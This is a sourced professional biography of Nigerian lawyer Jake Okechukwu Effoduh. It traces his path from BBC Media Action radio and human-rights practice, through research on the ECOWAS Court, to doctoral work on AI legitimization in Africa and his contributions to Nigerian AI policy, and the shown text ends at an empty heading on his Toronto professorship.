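# Jake Okechukwu Effoduh: a professional biography, from Nigerian human-rights lawyer to Toronto law professor

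## How did Effoduh become a human-rights lawyer in Nigeria?

Jake Okechukwu Effoduh is a Nigerian lawyer and former radio presenter who has taught since January 2024 at the Lincoln Alexander School of Law, part of Toronto Metropolitan University in Canada. His post is tenure-track, according to TheCable's *Nigeria’s Jake Effoduh appointed assistant professor at Canadian law school*, meaning it can become permanent after a review. He now works mainly on the law of artificial intelligence (AI). He came to this subject through HIV programmes on Nigerian radio, free legal work for minorities and the study of West Africa's human-rights court.

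Most of what is known about Effoduh's years in Nigeria comes from interviews with him, his own website and short biographies published by universities and conferences. These sources overlap heavily, so a claim that appears in several of them may have only one origin.

### From diploma to the Bar

To practise in Nigeria, law graduates must also attend the Nigerian Law School, a state institution that teaches procedure, drafting and professional ethics, and pass its Bar examinations. The Body of Benchers, a panel of senior judges and lawyers, then calls those who pass to the Bar. They enrol at the Supreme Court as both barristers and solicitors, so they can argue in court and advise clients.

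In a 2016 interview with TalkMedia Africa, *Nigerian born Rights Lawyer, Broadcaster and Actor, Jake Effoduh talks #FreeAndEqualNaija Campaign*, Effoduh recalled spending some years at home after secondary school, waiting for a university place through the national admissions board. When none came, he took a two-year diploma in law at the University of Abuja, then went on to a degree in public and international law, which he finished in 2010.

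The fullest list of Effoduh's early work is in *Jake Okechukwu Effoduh*, a profile from Osgoode Hall Law School in Toronto, where he later did his doctorate. It includes his 45-page final-year thesis, "Clinical Legal Education: An Imperative for Law Students in Nigerian Universities". In clinical legal education, students work under a qualified lawyer's supervision on the problems of real clients, who usually cannot pay. Badejogbin (2025), in *Protection of Linguistic Diversity & Access to Justice for All*, describes access to justice for poor Nigerians as a long-standing and growing concern, and law clinics as one response to it. Effoduh also had practical experience in this area, having helped found the pro bono office at his own law school. He returned to Abuja as a visiting lecturer from 2013 to 2015 and taught a course called Law in Practice to fourth- and fifth-year students.

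Sources differ on when Effoduh qualified as a lawyer. On his website, he lists the Law School under 2011 and says he qualified there, but gives no separate year for his call to the Bar. The Green Institute, a Nigerian sustainability organisation, also describes him as a human-rights lawyer from 2011. But in the 2016 interview he said he was called in 2012, and other biographical accounts give the month as February. He most likely took the Law School course in 2011 and joined the Bar early in 2012.

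Effoduh's anthology *A Decade at the Bar*, published in 2022 and added to his university's online repository in 2023, is consistent with that date. It began with a collection of photographs that prompted 35 lawyers to look back on the Law School ten years after their call to the bar. They write about moving from legal education into practice, and about the other paths some of them took. The excerpts on Effoduh's website include one by Folarin Falana, better known in Nigeria as the rapper Falz.

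### Radio

Effoduh needed money to study. He told TalkMedia Africa that he choreographed for performers, sold song lyrics, organised shows and acted on stage before hearing in 2006 about an audition for a radio presenter. He got the job, and radio helped pay for the rest of his legal education. He has given his age at the time as 19 in one interview and 17 in another, but he was born in December 1987, so he was 18 for nearly all of 2006.

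The programme was "Flava", a weekly magazine show for young people from BBC Media Action, the BBC's international development charity. It covered sexual health, above all HIV. *5 Minutes with Jake Okechukwu Effoduh*, Igwe's interview for Nigeria's Guardian, describes him recording in markets, mechanics' yards, bus stops, schools and traffic jams. In mid-2020 Effoduh described the method in more detail to the podcaster Tiffany Yu, in *Tiffany & Jake*. He would spend days, sometimes weeks, with a person living with HIV, walk with them to the health centre, watch how their family treated them and base the broadcast on that. Radio suited the subject because listeners could hear people speak without seeing their faces.

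In 2013 he moved to "Talk Your Own: Make Naija Better", another weekly BBC Media Action programme ("Naija" is slang for Nigeria). It covered schools, electricity, water and roads, and what citizens could do about them. TalkMedia Africa's *Nigeria’s Okechukwu Effoduh to deliver Keynote Address at the University of Oxford* (2017) lists approaches to officials, public petitions and legal protest among the remedies it explored.

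By Effoduh's account, his radio work turned him towards human rights. In a profile by Osgoode Hall Law School, he recalled making programmes on police brutality, discrimination at work, forced disappearances and the disenfranchisement of women, and growing uneasy about only telling people's stories. He said of some of the people he interviewed, "I felt like I should have been leading them to court." He was already studying law at Abuja when he auditioned, so radio can explain the kind of lawyer he became but not why he chose law. His early research on HIV and the law came directly from his broadcasts.

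The number of listeners is hard to establish. Osgoode Hall Law School's *Osgoode LLM Student Jake Okechukwu Effoduh To Deliver Keynote Address In May* (2017) reports an audience across West Africa, while the Nigerian outlets describe national programmes.

| Source | Programme | Stations | Weekly listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igwe | Flava | about 90 | more than 24 million (not stated as weekly) |
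| TalkMedia Africa, 2017 | Flava | 103 | over 25 million |
| TalkMedia Africa, 2017 | Talk Your Own | 150 | no figure |
| TalkMedia Africa, 2016, interviewer's question | Talk Your Own | about 115 | about 24 million |
| TalkMedia Africa, 2016, introduction | a radio magazine, since 2006 | over 150 | more than 30 million |
| Osgoode Hall Law School, 2017 | his BBC Media Action work | no figure | 25–30 million |

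The numbers for "Flava" are close together and could come from different years as the network grew. The two sets in the 2016 interview are harder to reconcile. All the figures come from interviews with Effoduh or notices about him, none from the broadcaster, and no source cites a survey for the listener totals. Repetition of the figures adds little support, since YNaija's *Jake Okechukwu Effoduh to deliver Keynote Address at the Human Welfare Conference*, labelled "Sponsored", gives the same station counts as TalkMedia Africa's 2017 notice in almost the same sentences, though one calls "Flava" Nigeria's "most widespread" programme and the other its "most popular". The evidence supports only an audience in the millions on around a hundred stations or more.

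Sources differ on whether Effoduh spent eleven or twelve years on air. Osgoode's list of his posts and Open AIR's *Jake Okechukwu Effoduh*, a profile from a research network on African innovation, both give eleven. His own website and Refined NG's *Jake Okechukwu Effoduh* give twelve. They may just be counting differently, since his last listed work for BBC Media Action, a documentary on the damage that oil refining does to nearby communities, dates from April 2017, eleven years after his audition but in the twelfth calendar year. His website also puts the two programmes on over 150 stations, while Refined NG puts them on over 100.

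The work won him several awards. TalkMedia Africa's 2017 list includes Best Community Journalist at the Nigeria Radio Awards in 2012, a Future Awards prize for community activism in 2014 and African Broadcaster of the Year in 2016. Igwe's interview names the 2012 award as Best Community Radio Presenter and also lists a Presenter of the Year title for 2013. In 2012, the US State Department took him and other foreign journalists on a ten-day tour about the rights of lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender (LGBT) people, where they met campaigners on both sides. He told Yu that he came home wanting to interview Nigerian parents who accepted a gay child, but struggled to find one who would speak on air.

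### Practice

Nigeria requires a year of national service from most young graduates. Effoduh spent his, from November 2011 to November 2012, at the law firm of Afe Babalola, one of the country's most prominent senior advocates. In 2013 he became a research fellow at the Nigerian Institute of Advanced Legal Studies, a government research body in Abuja and Lagos, where he spent four years, according to Osgoode's profile. He wrote on the topics the institute's books required, including special taxation as a tool against money laundering, a century of Nigerian economic development, and the duty of companies to respect human rights. *Publications*, the list on his website, also includes a chapter on the United Nations and the laws of war. Only part of this work concerns human rights, and its range suggests a young generalist.

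Effoduh also did anti-corruption work, probably for the Presidential Advisory Committee Against Corruption, which the Nigerian government set up in August 2015. Osgoode's profile lists one year as law officer to a "Presidential Advisory Council", and TalkMedia Africa's 2017 notice describes him as legal officer at a "think-tank" that advised on corruption prosecutions and criminal justice reform. Neither names the committee, but State House's *Presidential Advisory Committee Against Corruption* lists the same two tasks in its mandate. The dates of that year are unclear, since he was already a master's student in Toronto when the notice appeared in April 2017.

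Alongside these posts, Effoduh founded the Lawyers League for Minorities in Nigeria, a group of human-rights lawyers who take cases for free for people facing discrimination or abuse because they belong to a minority. According to TalkMedia Africa's 2017 notice, his own human-rights practice covered workers' rights, social and economic rights, the persecution of people over their sexual orientation, and the legal protection of sex workers. He was also vice-president of the Sickle Cell Aid Foundation from 2010 to 2013 and worked on its campaign of free genotype tests, which show whether a person carries the gene for the disease.

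His research on sex workers is the best-documented part of this early advocacy. In August 2011 he spent three weeks among sex workers in the Federal Capital Territory, the district around Abuja, and in July 2012 he presented a poster on the subject at the International AIDS Conference in Washington. He told Yu that Nigerian law gave sex workers no protection or recognition, so health campaigns had trouble reaching them, and that a country could not deal with HIV if it could not reach a group with a high rate of infection. He also told her that more than 40 per cent of sex workers in Nigeria had suffered serious abuses, from assault and rape to killings. He gave no sample size, and three weeks in one territory could not yield a national rate. His argument does not depend on that figure, however, but on whether people whom the law does not protect will come forward to health services.

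From 2014 he also helped to run #FreeAndEqualNaija, a campaign with no budget, held each year on Human Rights Day, 10 December, and modelled on a United Nations campaign for LGBT equality. He told TalkMedia Africa that the 2015 edition had engaged over a million Nigerians online and that seven radio stations had carried interviews with people who had suffered abuse. He volunteered that the organisers had no evidence of having changed anyone's views. Nigeria's Same Sex Marriage (Prohibition) Act had come into force in January 2014, and Effoduh told Yu that activism in support of LGBT rights could bring ten years in prison. He said that he still received threats.

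He said in the same conversation that human-rights law does not pay, and his practice went beyond it. In 2016 he named record labels, a market women's union, farms, political parties and non-governmental organisations among his clients, and described a typical day as a morning in court, an afternoon in the studio and an evening of meetings. He later became a partner at Praxis & Gnosis Law, an Abuja firm that offers legal and business advice. According to Osgoode's profile, he was there for five years.

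### Advocacy beyond Nigeria's courts

According to several profiles, his advocacy also reached international bodies. The two that matter most for a Nigerian lawyer are the ECOWAS Court and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. The ECOWAS Court, in Abuja, is the court of the Economic Community of West African States. Since 2005, individuals have been able to bring human-rights complaints there against member states without first going through their national courts. Its judgments are binding, but it relies on governments to carry them out. The African Commission, based in Banjul in the Gambia, oversees the African Charter, the continent's main human-rights treaty. It reviews reports from states and hears complaints, normally only after the complainant has tried the national courts, and it issues recommendations. Both bodies can help clients whose complaint is about a national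 law itself.

On his website, Effoduh claims a history of advocacy in the ECOWAS system, the African Commission and the United Nations Human Rights Council. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Jake Okechukwu Effoduh* credits him with legal advocacy at all three and adds the Inter-American Commission and the East African Court. Neither page names a case, a client or a filing, nor do the profiles by Open AIR, Refined NG and the Green Institute. He told Yu that he had handled discrimination cases in Nigeria but did not name any.

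"Advocacy" can include work other than appearing as counsel. Osgoode's long list of his activities includes only one dated appearance before any of these bodies. In November 2020, he spoke on an expert panel about technology and human rights at a session of the African Commission, rather than appearing as counsel.

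## How did graduate study abroad lead him from human rights to AI?

Effoduh earned his first foreign degree while working in Nigeria. From 2013 to 2015 he held a Commonwealth Distance Learning Scholarship, a British award that lets people in developing Commonwealth countries study for a UK master's degree from home. The dates match his course in international human rights law at the University of Oxford, which he completed in 2015. They also overlap with his teaching in Abuja and his research post at the Nigerian Institute of Advanced Legal Studies.

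In his Oxford thesis, Effoduh argued that Nigeria's Same Sex Marriage (Prohibition) Act breached international standards on freedom of association. Besides banning same-sex marriage, the Act makes it a crime to register, run or support a gay club, society or organisation, so the state can punish people for meeting or campaigning. Nigeria has ratified two treaties that protect freedom of association, the African Charter and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Both allow some limits on that freedom, and the legal dispute is whether they allow a ban this broad. In 2015 Effoduh also wrote an opinion article on the Act and the right to privacy.

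The next year he joined several short programmes. The Mandela School of Public Governance at the University of Cape Town made him an Emerging African Leaders fellow, and in July 2016 he presented a paper there on activism and security in northern Nigeria. The Dutch foreign ministry gave him a visitors' award, and in September he spoke in The Hague about peace and justice. Judging by their titles, neither talk was about technology.

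### A panel in Tianjin

Effoduh's turn to AI began in China, according to a profile by Osgoode Hall Law School. In June 2016 he went to Tianjin for the World Economic Forum's Annual Meeting of the New Champions, the summer counterpart to its Davos meeting. He took part in a panel on how to regulate AI, and afterwards decided to focus his research on the adoption of AI in Africa.

The profile dates from years later, when he expected to finish his doctorate within months, and some of its details fit poorly with other records. Osgoode's list of his talks has only one entry for Tianjin, a session called "Africa's Human Development in the Fourth Industrial Revolution", where he was a discussant. That session may have touched on AI regulation, or he may have sat on another panel that he did not list. The profile also describes him as a master's student at Osgoode at the time, but his scholarships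 for that degree cover 2016–17, so he had probably not yet started in June 2016.

Effoduh did not move from human rights to AI straight away. When Osgoode Hall Law School announced his Oxford keynote in April 2017, it introduced him as a broadcaster, human-rights defender, health activist and lawyer, and did not mention AI. That November he finished his master's thesis on environmental justice. Apart from one book review, the earliest item under AI in his own list of publications is from November 2019.

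The phrase "Fourth Industrial Revolution" connects Tianjin to Effoduh's later work. Klaus Schwab, the World Economic Forum's founder, popularised it as a term for the spread of AI, robotics and similar technologies. It appears in the title of Effoduh's Tianjin session, his Oxford keynote in May 2017, a conference talk in 2018 and a guest lecture on activism that he gave at Osgoode from 2018. He also reviewed Schwab's book of that name in 2017. The Tianjin meeting may well have started his interest, but the decision probably concerned his doctorate, which he began about two years later. He also told Silverberg, in *How TMU’s Jake Effoduh prepares law students for AI’s real impacts*, that he had loved "new, shiny things" as a child, and wondered with a laugh whether that was the origin.

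### Oil, schools and the ECOWAS Court

Effoduh paid for his master's degree at Osgoode with a York University award and a scholarship from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think-tank. He wrote in his acknowledgements that he could not have pursued the degree without this funding. His supervisor was Obiora Okafor, a Nigerian professor of international law, and the thesis draws on Okafor's ideas throughout.

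Effoduh (2017), in *The ECOWAS Court, Activist Forces, and the Pursuit of Environmental and Socioeconomic Justice*, asked how campaigners had used the court on behalf of poor communities, especially in the Niger Delta, where oil has polluted farmland and fishing waters for decades. He introduced the subject with a journalist's account of visiting a Delta village in March 2017. A boy ran up with a small lobster he had just caught, and the journalist opened it and found crude oil inside.

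Nigeria's constitution directs the state to protect the environment and work towards free education, but bars the courts from enforcing these duties. Effoduh searched the country's most widely used law reports from October 1999 to July 2012 for cases in which this bar came up, and stopped counting at 170. Parliament can make a constitutional goal an enforceable right by passing a statute. It had done so for basic education, and a Nigerian court enforced that right in 2017.

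The ECOWAS Court offered campaigners another route. Effoduh examined three of its judgments, from 2010, 2012 and 2014, all in suits by the Socio-Economic Rights and Accountability Project (SERAP), a Nigerian non-governmental organisation (NGO). The 2010 case was about basic education. In the 2012 case, about oil pollution, the judges held that a state must respect the rights in treaties it has joined, whatever its own constitution provides. They ordered Nigeria to repair the damage in the Delta, prevent more of it and hold the polluters to account. Effoduh pointed out that the judges did not expressly assign responsibility to the oil companies.

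He worked from documents, including the judgments, treaties, Nigerian laws, NGO reports and news articles. To judge what the three cases had achieved, he used Okafor's distinction between compliance and correspondence. A government complies when it does what a court has ordered. Correspondence is broader and includes any change in how national institutions think or act that is at least partly due to an international human-rights body. In Okafor's theory, this change depends on activist forces (the civil-society groups, lawyers and campaigners who press for human rights) and sympathetic judges, who take arguments from the international body into ministries, parliament and national courts. Effoduh used "activist forces" mostly to mean NGOs.

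He found signs of correspondence in all three branches of Nigeria's government and concluded that activists had caused nearly all of it. He also conceded that the people of the Delta still lacked the justice they were owed and that the constitutional bar remained. His evidence therefore supports a claim about official thinking much more than one about living conditions.

### Testing the court's influence

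Effoduh continued this research with Okafor after his master's degree. In a 2020 book chapter, they presented the court as a promising resource for activists who work on behalf of the poor, partly because it gives individuals direct access.

Two years later, Effoduh and three co-authors published a larger study. *On the Modest Impact of West Africa’s International Human Rights Court* (Okafor, Owie and colleagues, 2022) examined the court's effect on Nigeria's executive between 2004 and 2019. The four interviewed 43 people chosen for their knowledge of the court: five of its seven judges, two senior legal staff, ten government officials, and 26 human-rights lawyers and activists. They checked each account against documents or other interviews.

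Nigeria's record was mixed by the usual measure, compliance with judgments. A judge of the court said in 2019 that the government had complied with 11 of the 25 judgments against it, or 44 per cent. The court's chief registrar counted compliance with 35 of 64 decisions across West Africa by 2018, about 55 per cent. The researchers argued that these figures left out most of the court's influence, and gave seven examples of correspondence.

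| Matter | At the ECOWAS Court | In Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| Oil pollution (SERAP) | Judgment against Nigeria, 2012 | Officials discussed the judgment when planning a clean-up |
| Pollution and education (SERAP) | Two judgments against Nigeria | The National Human Rights Commission's draft action plan described social and economic rights as enforceable |
| Colonel Dasuki, in detention for years | Ruling on his case | The government eventually released him |
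| Apo Eight, motorcycle-taxi drivers killed by security forces | Order for compensation | The government paid a much smaller sum, set by the Commission |
| Sa'adatu Umar, in police detention with her children | Suit inadmissible | Police released her |
| Dorothy Njemanze, an actress assaulted by city agents | Judgment against Nigeria, 2017 | The Commission summoned police and city officials |
| Aliyu Tasheku, a suspected Boko Haram member | Suit inadmissible | Police released him two weeks after he filed it |

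The Njemanze case has some of the better evidence. Officers in Abuja had been rounding up women they found outdoors at night, on suspicion of sex work. When Njemanze petitioned the Commission in 2013, it only wrote a letter to a government agency. After the ECOWAS judgment, the Commission held a hearing, trained law enforcement officers and set up investigative panels. A senior Commission official told the researchers that the judgment had "partly informed" its policies. Njemanze had also made a film and run a media campaign, so the judgment was only one source of pressure. Effoduh had earlier done his own research on sex workers in the same territory.

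The court's part in the Umar and Tasheku cases is harder to identify. Nigerian judges had already ordered both releases, and the ECOWAS Court declined to hear either case. The researchers argued that the publicity around a new suit had pushed the police to act. For Umar, however, their cited source is an interview with the lawyer who planned her case, who had an obvious interest in believing it worked.

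In the pollution example, the government set up its clean-up agency on paper in July 2012, five months before the judgment, and Okafor and colleagues accepted that the judgment alone had not caused this. They found the judgment's influence in later meetings, and in 2016 the environment minister cited the judgment as one reason for the clean-up. Their source for much of this is Effoduh's own master's thesis, so the article adds little independent support for his findings.

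The study makes a good case that the court gave activists a useful means of pressure, but it is less convincing on how much change the court caused by itself. Correspondence is a generous measure because a release can count even when the court rejected the suit. Okafor also devised the theory, supervised the thesis that first applied it to these cases and was the article's lead author, so a test by outsiders would carry more weight.

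The researchers described the court's effect as significant but limited. They credited it mainly to the energy of Nigerian activists, the court's openness to their arguments, and a political system that leaves some room for pressure. Of the 126 cases on the court's website in August 2020, 30 came from Nigeria, twice as many as from Togo, which ranked second. The court's location in Abuja also helped.

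A companion article by Okafor, Owie and Effoduh (2022), *The ECOWAS Court and Civil Society Activists in Nigeria*, described how the court had in turn shaped activism. In *Explaining the comparatively less robust human rights impact of the ECOWAS Court*, Okafor later examined why the court has had much less effect on Nigeria's legislature and judges than on its executive, although the executive is generally more authoritarian. This narrows Effoduh's 2017 finding of influence in all three branches. Enforcement also remains a problem. In February 2026, allAfrica's *West Africa* reported that governments had delayed carrying out several of the court's judgments or had carried them out only in part.

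### From legal information to AI

Effoduh began to move towards technology while he was still writing about the court. In 2017 he held a fellowship at Harvard Law School's Library Innovation Lab, which builds digital tools for legal and other public knowledge. That October he presented Law2Go, a digital library of human-rights laws and services, at a conference on online legal information in Newark, New Jersey. One profile dates the project to 2018, but he must have had at least a plan or a version of it by the time of the talk. He also held Osgoode's Harry W. Arthurs Fellowship in 2017–18, and in February 2018 he spoke at Osgoode on digital access to human-rights information in Nigeria.

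Law2Go addressed a problem he had seen in his student law clinic and radio work, that people cannot use rights they do not know about. It used technology as a new way to reach them, but had little to do with AI.

In July 2018 he spoke in Singapore on a wider subject, information technology and the pursuit of human rights in Africa. The conference was on Third World Approaches to International Law (TWAIL), a school that studies how international law reflects and sustains colonial inequality. By May 2019 he was treating technology as something the law had to control. *Presentations*, the list of talks on his website, includes a speech that month to company secretaries in Abuja on big data and data protection. Eight days later he gave a keynote in Lagos on activism for LGBT rights, so he was still speaking about human rights as well.

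In November 2019 he and Lindsey Tulloch launched "Computer Juju", a website and podcast. "Juju" is a West African word for charms and the supernatural power people attribute to them. The subtitle, "Legal Values for Artificial Intelligence in Africa", closely matched the field he was entering as a doctoral student. With the podcast he also returned to broadcasting, this time to explain a technology that many listeners might find as mysterious as magic.

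He also brought a research question about legitimacy with him. Okafor had argued that an international human-rights body should be judged partly by whether it wins broad popular legitimacy within a country. Near the end of his 2017 thesis, Effoduh noted that Nigeria's activists still had to win such legitimacy themselves. In his doctorate, he asked how African societies come to accept the use of AI as legitimate.

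## What did his doctoral research on AI in Africa examine?

Effoduh's dissertation, "Masquerade Dance in Tennis Shoes", examines the legitimization of AI, or how a society comes to accept the use of AI as proper. According to his summary for Osgoode Hall Law School, he mainly aims to find out whether and how this happens in English-speaking Africa, and how it affects people's enjoyment of their human rights. He also asks whether AI could ease or worsen the "legitimization crisis" of the region's activist forces.

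The summary does not explain the title. In much of West Africa, masked dancers represent ancestors or spirits in ceremonies called masquerades, so tennis shoes on a dancer suggest a foreign product in a local tradition.

### The activists' crisis

The idea of a legitimization crisis comes from Okafor, Effoduh's master's supervisor. In *Legitimizing human rights NGOs*, Okafor used evidence from Nigeria to argue that almost all the country's human-rights organisations lacked popular legitimacy and so had less influence than they could have. He thought they would have to change their structure, ideas and methods, and become mass movements.

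In *Obiora Chinedu Okafor, Legitimizing Human Right NGOs*, a review of the book, Ngugi (2007) traced the crisis to foreign funding. Other well-paid work was scarce in most African states, so founding an organisation and attracting donors could provide a very good living. An organisation that depends on foreign grants also needs members at home less, and a government can more easily dismiss it as speaking for outsiders.

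AI could plausibly have either effect, and his summary leaves both possibilities open. Cheap translation or legal-information tools might bring activists closer to people who have never dealt with them, as Effoduh had hoped to do with his digital library, Law2Go. But if foreign companies supply the tools and foreign donors pay for them, activists could look even less local.

### Fieldwork in three countries

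Effoduh studied Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa, which he called "the African Triangle". He chose them for their prominent use of AI, their political importance and their locations in the west, east and south of the continent. He combined legal analysis with interviews. According to his profile at Open AIR, he also looked at how biased algorithms, lack of equipment and too much faith in technical solutions affect the privacy, autonomy and inclusion of women and other vulnerable groups.

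The COVID-19 pandemic kept him from travelling for two years. He finished the fieldwork in April, according to an undated Osgoode profile. The year was probably 2023, because the profile also mentions the drafting of a Nigerian AI policy, and that work began in late 2022. He interviewed senior politicians, judges, software developers, activists and top policy officials. A few of the politicians and senior lawyers in Kenya and Nigeria were Osgoode graduates, which he said helped him get access. In some of the countries he also attended high-level meetings about how to adopt AI.

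This gave him good access to the people who decide how a state uses AI. The profile does not mention interviews with ordinary citizens, so it is less clear how he could measure popular legitimacy, which depends on what they think. It also does not say how many interviews he conducted. His seat at policy meetings may have shown him things officials would not say in an interview, but it also brought him close to the process he was studying.

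He told Osgoode that all three governments were keen to use AI in many public services but differed in how much interest they took in its effect on human rights. He found that they were importing "imperialistic and monopolistic elements" along with the technology. These could make the continent dependent on foreign infrastructure, hold back local products and compromise human rights. The reported findings don't include figures for how far adoption has gone.

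He thought that to prevent this, African countries needed both good laws and a public that understood the technology and helped decide how to use it. In a 2020 online talk for the Green Institute, he connected his new subject to his earlier work on oil pollution, saying "we cannot talk about human rights or AI without thinking about the environment".

### Seven ways to make AI acceptable

In an October 2020 article for Open AIR, *7 Ways that African States are Legitimizing Artificial Intelligence*, Effoduh had outlined how governments legitimize AI. He wrote it in response to reports that African countries were slow to adopt AI, and collected examples from across the continent.

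| How states legitimize AI | One of his examples |
|---|---|
| National strategies | Mauritius published a 70-page AI strategy, one of the first in Africa |
| Agencies and task forces | Kenya set up a task force on blockchain and AI, whose subjects included land titles and elections |
| Laws and regulations | Kenya passed a data-protection law that also covers personal data in AI systems |
| Public services | South Africa used gunshot detectors against poachers in the Kruger National Park and gun violence on the Cape Flats |
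| Education and research | Five South African universities hosted parts of a national AI research centre |
| Partnerships | Zimbabwe worked with the Chinese company CloudWalk on a large facial-recognition programme |
| Continental cooperation | African ministers adopted a joint declaration on AI in 2019 |

He called this stage "AI normative emergence" and expected a "cascading" of the technology to follow. The terms resemble those of a well-known model in international relations, in which a few advocates promote a new norm, many states adopt it in quick succession, and people eventually take it for granted. On this view, a strategy or task force matters even before it has practical results, because it presents AI use to officials and companies as normal for a state.

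The article provides good evidence of official endorsement but little evidence of public acceptance. A government can sign a contract for facial recognition while its citizens distrust the cameras. Some of the examples are only loosely about AI, such as blockchain records in Kenyan ministries or Ethiopia's agreement with the Chinese company Alibaba on an online trade platform. One example, Estonian soldiers patrolling in Mali with unmanned vehicles, is not about an African state's own choice.

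Many of the partners were foreign companies, including Google, Microsoft and Huawei, an early sign of the dependence he later found. Effoduh ended by warning that AI was "not a silver bullet" and could eliminate jobs, deepen inequality, invade privacy and help outsiders dominate Africans.

African governments have since gone further in at least two of the seven ways. Brookings' *How AI is impacting policy processes and outcomes in Africa* reports that 36 of the continent's 54 countries have enacted data-protection rules. In July 2024, the African Union's Executive Council endorsed the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which calls on member states to coordinate their national approaches.

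Effoduh also wrote about other uses of AI during these years. His list of publications includes a 2020 comment on whether a court should rely on a company's secret algorithm when sentencing, and 2021 journal articles on autonomous weapons and on the legitimization of customised sex robots. In June 2022, he presented a paper with the dissertation's title to other doctoral researchers at Sciences Po, a university in Paris.

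### Scholarships and the degree

In the second year of his doctorate, Effoduh won a Vanier scholarship, a Canadian federal award of $50,000 a year for three years. Osgoode dates it to 2019–2021. Over the same period, he held a Queen Elizabeth Scholarship from Open AIR, with a fellowship at the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society.

He received three more awards in 2021. Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council gave him a Michael Smith scholarship, and Carnegie Mellon University in the United States made him a research fellow at its Center for Human Rights Science. He also won the Social Impact Award for Nigeria in the StudyUK Alumni Awards, which honour graduates of British universities.

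Toronto Metropolitan University also lists a Harvard Kennedy School fellowship for him, but gives no date. He may have held it after 2022, since Osgoode's page has entries up to that year and doesn't mention the fellowship.

When Effoduh spoke to Osgoode for its profile, he expected to finish his doctorate within the year, but it took longer. He was still a candidate when he got his Toronto post, according to Law Times' *Lincoln Alexander School of Law appoints Jake Okechukwu Effoduh as assistant professor*. Osgoode still listed him as a candidate in August 2026, and a Toronto Metropolitan University page gives his title as "Dr" but his education as "PhD Candidate".

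Carolino (2026), in *Law Commission, Osgoode name first access to justice research fellow*, reported on 30 September that Effoduh had received his PhD from Osgoode that year, but did not give the month. Carolino dates his Osgoode master's degree to 2018, but Osgoode gives 2017. He finished his master's thesis in November 2017, so the university may have conferred the degree the following year. His doctoral thesis does not appear to be publicly available yet, so his own summaries are the only account of its findings.

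### Policy work as a doctoral student

Effoduh was also giving policy advice long before he finished his doctorate. In September 2021, Paradigm Initiative, an African digital-rights organisation, published his factsheet on AI in Nigeria and his survey of the people and institutions involved. He counted about 75 private organisations using, building or adopting AI systems.

Two months later, in *Towards A Rights-Respecting Artificial Intelligence Policy for Nigeria*, Effoduh (2021) made seven recommendations for the country's first AI policy. He called Nigeria an AI champion in Africa, wanted the state to invest in networks and data storage, and urged a large expansion of training for a young population with high unemployment.

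His strongest warnings were about policing, criminal justice, immigration and national security. Software that predicts crime learns from past records, so if the police have treated an ethnic group unfairly, it can repeat the pattern. Effoduh argued that a prediction is only a probability and should not by itself count as reasonable suspicion. He added that profiling people by their religion or travel history could undermine the constitution's presumption of innocence.

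On privacy, he found Nigeria's existing data-protection regulation inadequate and called for a full statute and an independent ombudsman. He pointed out that the government was the largest processor of data.

He also wrote, citing research on digital colonialism, that more than 90 per cent of the software used in Nigeria came from abroad. To reduce this dependence, he proposed that public bodies favour local systems where they could. When they bought foreign ones, they should describe the problem and let suppliers propose solutions, and insist on open licences and compatible systems so that they could change supplier later.

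Finally, he wanted a human-rights impact assessment of every AI system before Nigeria adopted it. This would be hard to carry out as written, because it would apply to spam filters as well as police databases, and the brief does not specify who would do the assessments or pay for them.

By then he was also working with the World Economic Forum. By his account, its meeting in Tianjin had turned him towards AI. In late 2020 the Forum chose him for its Global Future Council on Frontier Risks. According to Osgoode Hall Law School's *PhD candidate and Vanier Scholar Jake Okechukwu Effoduh selected as a member*, the council was to identify shocks that could hit the next generation and propose policies to prepare for them. Other members included Ngaire Woods, the founding dean of Oxford's school of government. Effoduh was one of several contributors to the frontier-risks pages of the Forum's *Global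 Risks Report 2021*, and in June 2021 he called for regulation of AI-powered weapons in an article for the Forum.

The pandemic delayed his fieldwork but also led to a new role as chief counsel of the Africa-Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Innovation Consortium (ACADIC), a research network that uses AI and large data sets to help governments prepare for disease outbreaks. According to Osgoode, he held the post for two years. The profiles describe the consortium's aims but not the legal work he did for it.

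Osgoode also credits him with "an important role" in winning York University a $7.25 million grant from Canada's International Development Research Centre for using AI and big data in managing outbreaks and health policy, but does not say what he contributed. The money may have gone to a related project, AI for Pandemic and Epidemic Preparedness, which Toronto Metropolitan University lists separately from ACADIC.

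According to the list of talks on Effoduh's website, Brazil's Federal Senate invited him on behalf of a commission of jurists to speak on 9 and 10 June 2022. The commission was preparing a single draft law on AI to replace three earlier bills, from 2019, 2020 and 2021. Effoduh joined a panel on the experience of other countries and was asked to comment on the bills. His list does not show whether the commission used any of his suggestions.

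### Nigeria's AI policy

Osgoode's profile also says that Effoduh led the drafting of Nigeria's comprehensive AI policy. The government's account does not support this, though it does not rule out that he had a leading role in part of the work.

The National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA) ran the process, which its director general described in a speech (Abdullahi, 2023, *AI requires policies to guide its development and deployment in Nigeria*). NITDA called for volunteers in August 2022, received 351 applications and chose 63 experts. They first met on 19 October and split into seven groups, on subjects such as health, finance and security. The full group held more than eight online meetings, the last on 7 March 2023. Abdullahi thanked the experts collectively, without naming a leader or mentioning Effoduh, who may have been one of them or may have chaired a group.

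Techeconomy's *National Policy on Artificial Intelligence Ready for Transmission to FEC* reported that month that the draft was meant to go to the Federal Executive Council, Nigeria's cabinet. A new minister, Bosun Tijani, then started a broader effort. In August 2023, Peoples Gazette (2023) reported that he had unveiled an AI policy and was asking researchers of Nigerian descent worldwide to help create a national strategy. It is unclear how much of the volunteers' draft survived in either document.

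The ministry had drafted the *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024* (2024) by August 2024. The final version came out in September 2025 and covers 2025 to 2029, according to the OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2026).

The *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), published by Nigeria's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (NCAIR), lists Effoduh, with his Toronto law school, as number 116 of 151 contributors. The numbers do not seem to indicate rank. The strategy credits Tijani with conceiving it and the centre's director, Olubunmi Ajala, with its "modelling".

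The evidence therefore shows that Effoduh contributed to Nigeria's AI strategy, but not that he led the drafting of the earlier policy. His current university makes a more modest claim, crediting him on one page with contributing to AI policy in Nigeria and six other countries, and on another with informing it.

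## What has he done as a law professor in Toronto?

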